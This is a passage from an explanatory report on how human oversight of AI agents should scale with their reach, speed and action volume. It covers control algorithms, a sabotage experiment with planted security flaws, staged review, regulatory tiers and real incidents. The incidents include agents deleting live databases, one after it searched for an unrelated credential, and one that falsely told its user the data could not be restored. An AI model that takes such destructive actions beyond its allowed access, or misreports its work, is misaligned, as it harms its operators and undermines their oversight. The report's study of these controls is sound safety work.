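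Each option's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between the overseer's score for that option and its score for the baseline. The system picks the option with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the refund agent has three options for a complaint:

| Option | Usefulness | Penalty | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 2 |
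|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $400 | 0.9 | 1.2 | **0.9** | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Refund $50 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.45** | 0 |
| Pass to staff (baseline) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** |

Bold marks the winning option. As λ rises, the system moves from the large refund to the small one and then to the staff.

After each action, the system learns the loss, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, and changes λ by

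η × (loss − α)

where α is the target rate of harm and η the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful one. If more than one action in 20 does harm, λ keeps rising until the system chooses the baseline often enough to bring the rate down.

The guarantee is that after n actions the average loss is at most

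α + ((λ̄ − λ₀) / η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the level at which the system always chooses the baseline. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the bound is 16% after 100 actions, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

The proof assumes that the baseline does no harm and that the overseers always score other options differently from it. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, the action's penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop it. The shop's baseline, passing cases to staff, is also not harmless in practice if the fleet passes on more cases than staff can review.

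Feedback often arrives late. If the system learns of each loss up to D actions afterwards, the bound grows by D / n. This extra term shrinks over time, so the long-run average still meets the target. But D counts actions, and a faster agent takes more of them during the same delay. If complaints about bad refunds arrive an hour late, D is 600 for one copy of the agent and 12,000 for twenty. The guarantee permits that many additional harmful actions before the average settles, so the same delay in hours makes the assurance much weaker for the larger fleet.

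In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of carrying a security flaw that the researchers had told the agent to insert. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers, and each call received the patch and four random files from the project. The baseline was the patch written with the least effort.

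| Setting | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets but sacrificed many solved problems. The overseers also seem to have contributed little. A rule that ignored them and chose the thorough patch at random 9% of the time, and the baseline otherwise, would also have deployed about 5% flawed patches and would have solved about 13.5% of the problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the system can hold flawed patches to a set rate than that weak overseers can tell good patches from bad ones.

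When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the method stayed within about two percentage points of its target rate, while the rate under a voting rule that also adjusted itself rose well above the target. In a text adventure game with labelled ethical violations, a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's score, but a 5% target lowered the score by about a quarter.

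The researchers acknowledge that the method suits rare catastrophes poorly, because it reacts only after a loss and controls an average. It also shares the error budget's flaw of allowing more harm as the number of actions grows. A 5% target allows 500 harmful actions in 10,000 and 50,000 in a million. Because λ falls after every harmless action, the system keeps loosening until harm returns or λ reaches its lowest value.

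### Loosening checks on a good record

When an agent does well, dropping approval for its routine actions could make reviewers more careful with the remaining approvals, because long runs of harmless requests wear down their attention. The experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research recommend that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval, so that it gets more autonomy only after it has performed well.

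A medical pilot in Utah reduces physician review in stages. In October 2026, the state began to let an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

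If an agent makes no errors in n independent cases at a stage, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3 / n, with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which also applied to the miss rate of an automatic check. If the true error rate p were 3 / n, the chance of no errors in n cases, (1 − p)^n, would be only about 5%. With a single error, the limit rises to about 4.7 / n.

| Cases reviewed | Error rate could still be, with no errors | With one error |
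|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

A perfect record with 500 patients is therefore compatible with 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000. The rule also assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices half, the limits double to 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. Some errors may also go unnoticed for weeks, until a patient reacts badly to a treatment.

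These limits seem tolerable in Utah because the pilot restricts reach. For a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, 500 error-free cases would be far too few. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin and lasts one year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) confines the company to the activities in its approved proposal and requires all parties to sign any change. The company also may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the system's outputs, so it has a financial reason to find errors itself.

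The track record an agent needs also depends on how many cases it will handle next. To be confident of at most ten errors in the next 10,000 cases, a firm must show that the error rate is below 0.1%, which takes 3,000 cases without an error. For the same limit of ten errors in a million cases, it needs 300,000. The required record grows in proportion to the volume, which is a good reason to raise an agent's volume gradually.

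Sampling after the last stage has a similar limit. If the sample size stays constant, a fault takes just as long to find when the system handles more patients, so it does more harm in the meantime. Suppose a physician checks 50 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 1%. The chance of seeing at least one error each week is about 39%, so the physician finds the first one after two and a half weeks on average. By then, the system has written about 25 wrong prescriptions if it handles 1,000 patients a week, and about 250 if it handles 10,000.

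### An agent that decides when to ask

Under staged review, people decide when to loosen an agent's limits. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) examine when it would be safe to follow an agent's own preference for less oversight. In their model, the agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask first, while a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can correct the action only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee.

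Their main theorem is that, under two assumptions, if an agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch cannot make the person worse off. The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which each side's total value has a shared part, the potential, and a private part that depends only on what the other side does. The agent's private part doesn't change when it switches to playing, so any gain for the agent must come from a rise in the potential.

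The person's value changes by the same rise in the potential plus any change in the private component of that value. The second assumption, called "ask-burden", is that this private component does not fall when the agent stops asking. Both changes are then zero or positive, so the person's value cannot fall. The assumption could fail if, for example, a supervisor learns how the agent works by answering its questions.

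The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the person exactly the same reward, but this makes the theorem almost trivial, since whatever helps one then helps the other by definition. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for rewards that differ slightly. If each side's reward departs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1, this limit is 40 for a horizon of about 100 steps (γ = 0.99) and 400 for a horizon of about 1,000 steps (γ = 0.999). Small differences in aims can therefore matter more for agents that work for longer.

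Overman and Bayati tested the idea with two language models, one acting as the agent and the other as the person overseeing it, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training on a shared reward, the agent asked the simulated overseer at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. A firm would want this behaviour, but the researchers had built the risks and penalties into the training. Nobody has yet tested the result with human overseers.

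The theorem is about an agent's motives and doesn't cover its mistakes. If a refund agent believes a dishonest customer, it will pay the fraudulent claim without asking the shop, even if its aims are exactly the shop's. A firm that could confirm its agent shared its aims would already know much of what oversight is meant to find out. Until a firm can confirm this, it needs the power to intervene when the agent doesn't ask, and the model excludes that power by design.

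### When a record stops counting

An agent's track record applies only to the model, tools, permissions and kind of work that produced it. A new model can be better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled well. A firm that rents its model should therefore keep using the same version, or treat each update as a new agent.

With a new tool, an agent can make errors that could not have appeared in its earlier record. A refund agent that has made 30,000 card refunds without error has not been tested on store credit. If the shop lets it read web pages, the agent is also exposed to hostile instructions hidden in them, which makes its existing permission to pay refunds more dangerous.

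Higher stakes change the standard the record has to meet. If the refund ceiling rises from $50 to $500, each error can cost ten times as much, so the shop needs an error rate a tenth as high and a clean record ten times as long to demonstrate it. The error rate may also rise, because larger refunds attract more capable fraudsters. Similarly, a good record with acne creams would be weak evidence that an agent could safely handle isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

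Instead of starting over after every change, the shop can run the new version of the agent on old complaints without making any payments, and have staff read only the cases where the old and new versions disagree. If they disagree on 2% of 10,000 complaints, staff would read 200 cases, which takes less than seven hours at two minutes each. This comparison finds differences between the versions but not mistakes they share, and it covers only the kinds of complaint the shop has already seen. The shop could then require approval again for the first live cases and release the new version in stages.

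An agent's record under one level of oversight may not predict its performance under the next, even if the agent hasn't changed. In Utah's first stage, the system's errors never reach a patient, so the record measures how often physicians disagree with the system, not how patients fare. An agent that can tell when someone is checking might also behave well only then, in which case a clean record under approval would not predict how it behaves afterwards. To test for that, the shop has to keep checking some actions at random after it stops approving them, without giving the agent any sign of which ones.

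## How do laws, standards and company policies tie checks to risk?

A firm that sets its own limits on an agent may set them too loosely, especially if other people bear the losses. Laws and technical standards limit that choice by sorting systems into tiers and requiring stronger checks in the higher ones. Several AI developers have published similar tiers for themselves. These schemes measure very different things, and most omit at least one of an agent's reach, speed and volume of action.

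| Scheme | What leads to a stricter tier | Reach | Speed | Action volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose | Partly | No | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Computing power used in training | Partly | No | Partly, through user numbers |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | What a model can do | Partly | No | Rarely |
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly users | Yes | No | Partly |
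| Surcharge on large banks | Size and connections | Yes | No | Partly, through payments |
| IEC 61508 safety standard | Severity of harm and frequency of danger | Yes | Partly | Yes |

### By use: the EU AI Act's high-risk list

Most requirements of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and the administration of justice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not a customer-service agent that pays refunds, unless it takes part in credit or insurance decisions. Otherwise, a shop that uses the refund agent mainly has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI and comply with data protection law.

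A small firm whose agent ranks 20 applicants a year is therefore in the strict tier, while the shop's twenty copies, which together issue 288,000 refunds worth $14.4 million a day, are outside it. The reason is that a person wrongly rejected for a job may never learn why, whereas a shop that overpays its customers loses its own money and has a strong incentive to notice. But the list works only if an agent's purpose is a good guide to the harm it can do. An agent with broad permissions can do harm that has little to do with its purpose, as when the PocketOS agent, which was there to write code, deleted a company's data.

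Purpose is also hard to define for an agent that can do many kinds of tasks. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider, the firm that develops and sells it, consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

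### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

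These requirements cover one part of oversight strength well, the power to intervene, and the other three only loosely. Article 14 does not set a share of actions to check, a maximum miss rate or a maximum delay. Its only numerical requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The number of confirmations therefore grows in proportion to the number of matches. However, national or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it seems disproportionate.

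Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", and whether that takes account of volume depends on how a regulator reads it. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but gives no period over which to measure the probability. An agent that acts far more often than another can carry the same risk per action but far more risk per day. Daily risk is the more sensible measure for deciding how many reviewers to employ, but Article 14 doesn't require firms to use it.

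Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive trials of how well oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but needs a trial to find out whether the person beside it would notice a fault and press the button in time. Ideally, the trial would include planted faults and an ordinary day's workload.

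### When the high-risk duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. One reason was a delay in the technical standards, which are meant to turn general duties such as Article 14 into specific requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the European standards bodies were aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026.

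A system already on the market when the duties start will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems used by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For example, a company might release a hiring agent in November 2027 with ten customers and have 10,000 two years later. Adding customers presumably doesn't count as a design change, so the agent could stay outside the rules while its action volume grew a thousandfold.

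The amendments mention agents by name only once, where "agentic AI" is listed under emerging technologies in the codes that testing bodies use to apply for official approval. The code describes what kind of system a body is qualified to assess and doesn't put agents in a higher tier.

The amendments also give the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator for AI, sole power to supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms. If a national authority suspects that such a system breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to announce whether it will. In four months, one copy of the refund agent would issue about 1.7 million refunds. The AI Office can start sooner on its own initiative, but regulators take months to do their work, so they can't replace a stop mechanism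 inside the firm.

### Overseers who cannot intervene in time

The strongest criticism in *Regulating AI Agents* is that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over an agent. People would have to follow an agent's behaviour in real time, although it acts at superhuman speed and may hand parts of its work to other agents. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger specified in advance, and an agent in a new situation can do harm that no trigger covers.

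The Act also divides oversight between an agent's provider and the firm that uses it, known as the deployer. The provider of a hiring agent must build in oversight measures or describe measures for the employer to adopt. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if serious risks appear and assign competent staff to oversee it. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that these duties do not clearly oblige the employer to set up the more complex measures the provider has specified. A court might read the duty to follow instructions more broadly, but until then an employer could leave a provider's sound approval step switched off.

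Information also gets lost between the firms. A provider that rents its model from a developer needs to know how the model behaves before it can tell customers what to watch for, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds the disclosure rules for model developers too general for that purpose. And the developer can't foresee which tools and permissions each customer will add.

The person assigned to oversee the agent may then take the blame for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame to protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The Act offers some defence by requiring overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but authority doesn't give them more time.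 The PocketOS founder had complete authority over his company and could still do nothing in nine seconds. An employee who has the right to stop a hiring agent but must check 400 rankings before lunch is in much the same position, because human attention fades quickly.

### By computing power: the 10²⁵ threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie most agents. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer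 above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows the figure before release and a regulator can check it against records. But it is fixed when training ends, so it doesn't reflect anything that happens afterwards. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations is below the threshold even if it runs a million agents, and one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above it even if it has only a hundred customers. The threshold can also become outdated quickly. As developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power, a dangerous model may need less of it, and Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary.

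The Commission can also place a model in the strict tier by decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Those criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, come closer to measuring leverage than the threshold does.

| Criterion | Part of leverage it reflects |
|---|---|
| Tools the model can use | Reach |
| Level of autonomy and scalability | Speed and action volume, loosely |
| Registered business users in the EU | Action volume |
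| Registered end-users | Action volume |
| Number of parameters, training data and computing power | None directly |

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users. It calls this "reach", but the number shows how widely businesses use a model, not how much one action can affect. User numbers are also only a rough guide to action volume, since one business may run a single agent and another 20,000. A passage in the Act's preamble, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, suggests that the thresholds could reflect how many users a model may affect, which the 10²⁵ figure doesn't do.

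The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. It also says that agents are not a separate category under the Act and that the Commission's thinking on them is "only preliminary". The Commission could therefore designate a model because of what agents do with it, but no rule sets the point at which it must.

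Unlike the high-risk duties, the rules for general-purpose models are already in force. The European Commission began enforcing them in August 2026, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers of models with systemic risk can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers who follow it must test for several specified dangers, including loss of control, and must test the model with tools attached, as part of an agent. They must also define tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and leave a safety margin for improvements made after testing. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so that the developer decides in advance what would be too dangerous. *Regulating AI Agents* objects that the code identifies the ability to evade oversight as a source of risk but includes little on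 how to control agents, such as emergency stops.

### By capability: the companies' own frameworks

The leading AI companies also set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model with "high" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

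Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, crossing a capability threshold required the company to adopt a named, stricter standard of security and deployment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last updated in May 2026, keeps capability thresholds but adds Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for outside review of these reports.

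A capability threshold is the same whether a model runs in one copy or a million, so it hardly responds to action volume. The Risk Reports could account for volume better, because the total risk from all deployed models depends on how much people use them. One of Anthropic's thresholds also depends partly on how many copies of a model work on research. A model reaches it if AI doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling the productivity of its researchers would not count.

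Anthropic has also found thresholds difficult to apply. An early version of its policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. After a year, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

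In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. So it chose to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This makes sense when a measurement is uncertain, because a mistake about the threshold won't exempt a model from the stronger check.

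### By users: the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, puts a platform or search engine in its top tier once it has an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year, these services must assess the risks they pose to society, act to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. A small change to a recommendation system affects everyone who uses it, so the same mistake does more harm on a larger platform. This reasoning also applies to agents, whose mistakes can do more harm when they reach more people.

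Platforms are also measured against the threshold after launch. They publish their user numbers every six months, and one that grows past 45 million users moves up a tier even if its software hasn't changed. It moves back down only after a full year below the threshold.

The number of users is the wrong measure of an agent's risk, though. An agent with a single user that can move a bank's money could do more harm than one that only suggests recipes to 50 million people.

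### By size and connections: the surcharge on large banks

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, requires the world's most important banks to hold extra capital, which absorbs losses before they reach anyone else. It scores each bank on five equally weighted categories: size, connections to other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. The score is the bank's average share of the world total, in hundredths of a percentage point, so a share of 2.5% scores 250.

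| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. Every bank needs core capital of about 7% of this total, so even without a surcharge, a bank that doubles in size must double its capital. The surcharge makes the requirement rise faster than size. A bank with $1 trillion of these assets and a 1% surcharge needs $80 billion of core capital. If it doubles in size and its surcharge rises to 2%, it needs $180 billion, or 2.25 times as much. Supervisors want this because the failure of a very large bank also damages other banks. Agents that share memory and tools can spread harm in a similar way.

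The score has a weakness that would matter more for agents than for banks. It measures each bank's share of the world total, so no score would change if every large bank doubled in size at once. A similar score for AI companies would stay flat if every company's agents took ten times as many actions.

### By frequency: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers work out how much a protection has to reduce the risk, given the possible harm and how often the danger arises, and then assign the protection one of four safety integrity levels. Each level has one set of limits for protections needed no more than once a year and another for those needed more often.

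| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure each time | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The measure changes because frequent use leaves no time for repairs. Engineers will probably find a fault in a rarely needed shutdown system during a routine test, before the next emergency. But if a machine needs its protection every few minutes, almost every failure of that protection leads to an accident.

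Suppose a device breaks down at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and engineers test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A breakdown goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that the device is broken at any given moment is

2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088

This is slightly less than 1 in 100, which puts the device in level 2. If an emergency arises once every ten years, the device will fail to prevent one about every 1,140 years. If engineers install the same device on a machine that needs it every few minutes, its level depends instead on its hourly failure rate. That rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is only level 1, and an accident will happen about every 57 years. More frequent use has lowered the device's level and made accidents 20 times as common.

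With its 17% miss rate, the classifier in Claude Code would not meet even the level 1 requirement for protections that are rarely needed. For an agent that attempts ten harmful actions a day, level 1 would allow less than one miss in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), while the classifier would miss an average of 1.7 a day. Its miss rate would have to fall below 0.0024% to meet that limit.

That comparison is stricter than most agents need, since IEC 61508 protects people from injury and few coding errors hurt anyone. The numerical limits also suit parts that fail at random. Software fails the same way every time the same conditions occur, so the standard controls it mainly by requiring certain design and testing methods. It also advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. The change of unit is the more useful lesson for agents. A limit on the share of harmful actions missed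 may be adequate for an agent that seldom does anything dangerous, but a busy agent needs a limit on misses per hour or per year.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. In the refund shop, a $400 payment might count as high-stakes, and almost any refund is hard to reverse.

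The first two triggers respond to reach. Only the trigger for unusual behaviour could respond to speed or volume, and only if the shop has measured what is usual. It would detect an agent that suddenly pays three times as many refunds as yesterday, but not one whose refunds grow by 10% a week, even though that agent would be paying 142 times as many after a year.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary, general framework for managing AI risks, with no fixed tiers. In early 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation consulted companies on the security of agents. Microsoft proposed sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, warned of approval fatigue. In a draft on securing agents, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency treats overwhelming the human overseer as a separate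 danger, because an attacker can flood a reviewer with requests until one harmful action gets past review.

### Steps or a continuous scale

Nearly all of these schemes use steps, which are easy to enforce because the firm and the regulator need to agree only on whether a number is above or below a threshold. A small company can quickly find out that a rule doesn't apply to it, and a court can settle a dispute without estimating risk precisely.

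A fixed threshold lets people avoid review by staying at or just below it. If the shop reviews every refund above $50, a fraudster who wants $400 can submit eight claims for $50 without any review. Suppose the shop instead reviews refunds at random, with a probability that rises with the amount: 10% for $50, 80% for $400, and 100% from $500. Eight $50 claims then have a 57% chance of at least one review, and the expected number of reviews is 0.8, the same as for a single $400 claim. The US market access rule closes the same loophole for share orders.

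Banks also respond to stepped requirements. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, one more point on its score can raise the capital it must hold by $5 billion. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that some of the largest banks reduced their scored activities at year-end, when supervisors measured them, and expanded them again afterwards. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. The US Federal Reserve had proposed in 2023 to raise the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. The same bank would then avoid only $1 billion of extra capital by staying below a threshold.

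AI developers have a similar incentive to stay just below a threshold. A company planning a model slightly above 10²⁵ operations could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and lose almost no capability. The Commission can also designate models by other criteria, which weakens this incentive but makes the rule less predictable.

A continuous scale avoids a sharp threshold but requires a formula for how much oversight each extra unit of risk needs. Banks have decades of loss data for estimating one, and supervisors still argue about it. Nobody has comparable data for agents, so a precise-looking formula might be no better founded than a few rough tiers. A continuous scale also gives every firm a reason to dispute how its risk is measured, whereas with tiers only firms near a threshold have much to gain from a dispute. Small steps, based on measurements over a long period, seem a reasonable compromise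 for quantities a firm can count, such as payments. They suit permissions less well, because a permission such as deleting a database is either granted or not.

Neither design helps if nobody measures again after release. The AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace does not meet the Act's requirements. But an agent can come to take a thousand times as many actions as it did at release without any change in how it behaves.

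Regular counts only partly solve this problem. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may go six months between counts, and once designated it has four months to comply with the stricter rules. A platform rarely grows much in ten months, but a fleet of agents growing tenfold a year would be almost seven times as large by then. The shop already records every refund as the agent pays it, so it could compare the total with a limit every minute. A regulator would need access to the shop's records to do the same, and would have to trust that they were complete.

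## What shows that fixed controls have become inadequate?

A fixed control has become inadequate if it used to keep losses within what the firm could tolerate and no longer does, even though nobody has weakened it. A firm's own records can provide evidence of this, but they must show that the control failed more often, or with larger losses, as the agent's reach, speed or volume of action increased and the control stayed the same.

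Suppose the shop can afford to lose $5,000 to any one fault. Its supervisor needs 30 minutes to notice a faulty refund agent and switch it off, and one copy loses $1,500 in that time. Three copies with the same fault lose $4,500, and four lose $6,000. Adding the fourth copy therefore makes the 30-minute stop inadequate, even though the supervisor is as fast as before.

A stop button that doesn't work would fail even with a single slow agent, so its failure isn't evidence that the agent's reach, speed or volume of action has outgrown the control. To tell whether a control was outgrown or was inadequate from the start, it helps to imagine a person making the same mistake with the same permissions, at a person's pace. If the control would still have failed, it was missing or badly built.

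Rapid growth in what agents can do doesn't by itself show that controls are inadequate either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards may still have a margin while the gap between capability and control widens, and that a gap may already be unsafe even if it isn't growing. The shop's exposure tripled when it went from one copy to three, but it was still within its limit.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused a much smaller share of dangerous commands after many prompts than early in a session. This is the cleanest comparison available, though it is imperfect, and incidents at real firms are much harder to interpret.

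### Agents that deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit when the agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr, the business community he founded, says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

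The warnings were the only control. Replit's platform could not enforce a freeze, and the app used one database for both testing and live data. The agent later wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of the project, but the time between the deletion and its discovery seems to be unpublished.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Because the agent was wrong about the recovery, its account of the timing is also unreliable, and "in seconds" is only a rough guide.

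Even a faster supervisor would have had almost no time to act, and a slow agent with the same access could have deleted the same data. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, which would have prevented this loss however fast the agent acted. The case is therefore evidence of a missing control. SaaStr adds that the changes still don't seem to enforce a freeze.

The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026 is harder to classify. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the timings in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It searched for another access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later,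 Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and his customers were handing over rental cars without booking records.

PocketOS had given the agent safety rules only as written instructions. The token was meant for managing web domains but gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the token creation steps didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Railway later recovered the data.

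Railway already had a control that would have worked. It waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through the website, but erased the volume at once if a program sent the same request. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so the 48-hour delay would have given him ample time to reverse it. Railway extended the delay to requests from programs a week after the incident (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

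The old arrangement was arguably adequate until agents began using it. Abdelwahab explains that it served automated scripts, which delete a volume only if somebody has written that instruction. An agent can decide by itself to delete one while trying to fix something else.

However, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee confirmed that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't make clear whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request. If it was a person, the control was too weak even before agents were involved. In any case, the agent at PocketOS added a bad decision and a search for credentials more than it added speed.

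Better models have not ended such mistakes. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused the live environment with the test one. Backups saved only part of the data. As in the Replit incident a year earlier, the agent had access to live data that it didn't need for a test.

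### Agents that overspent

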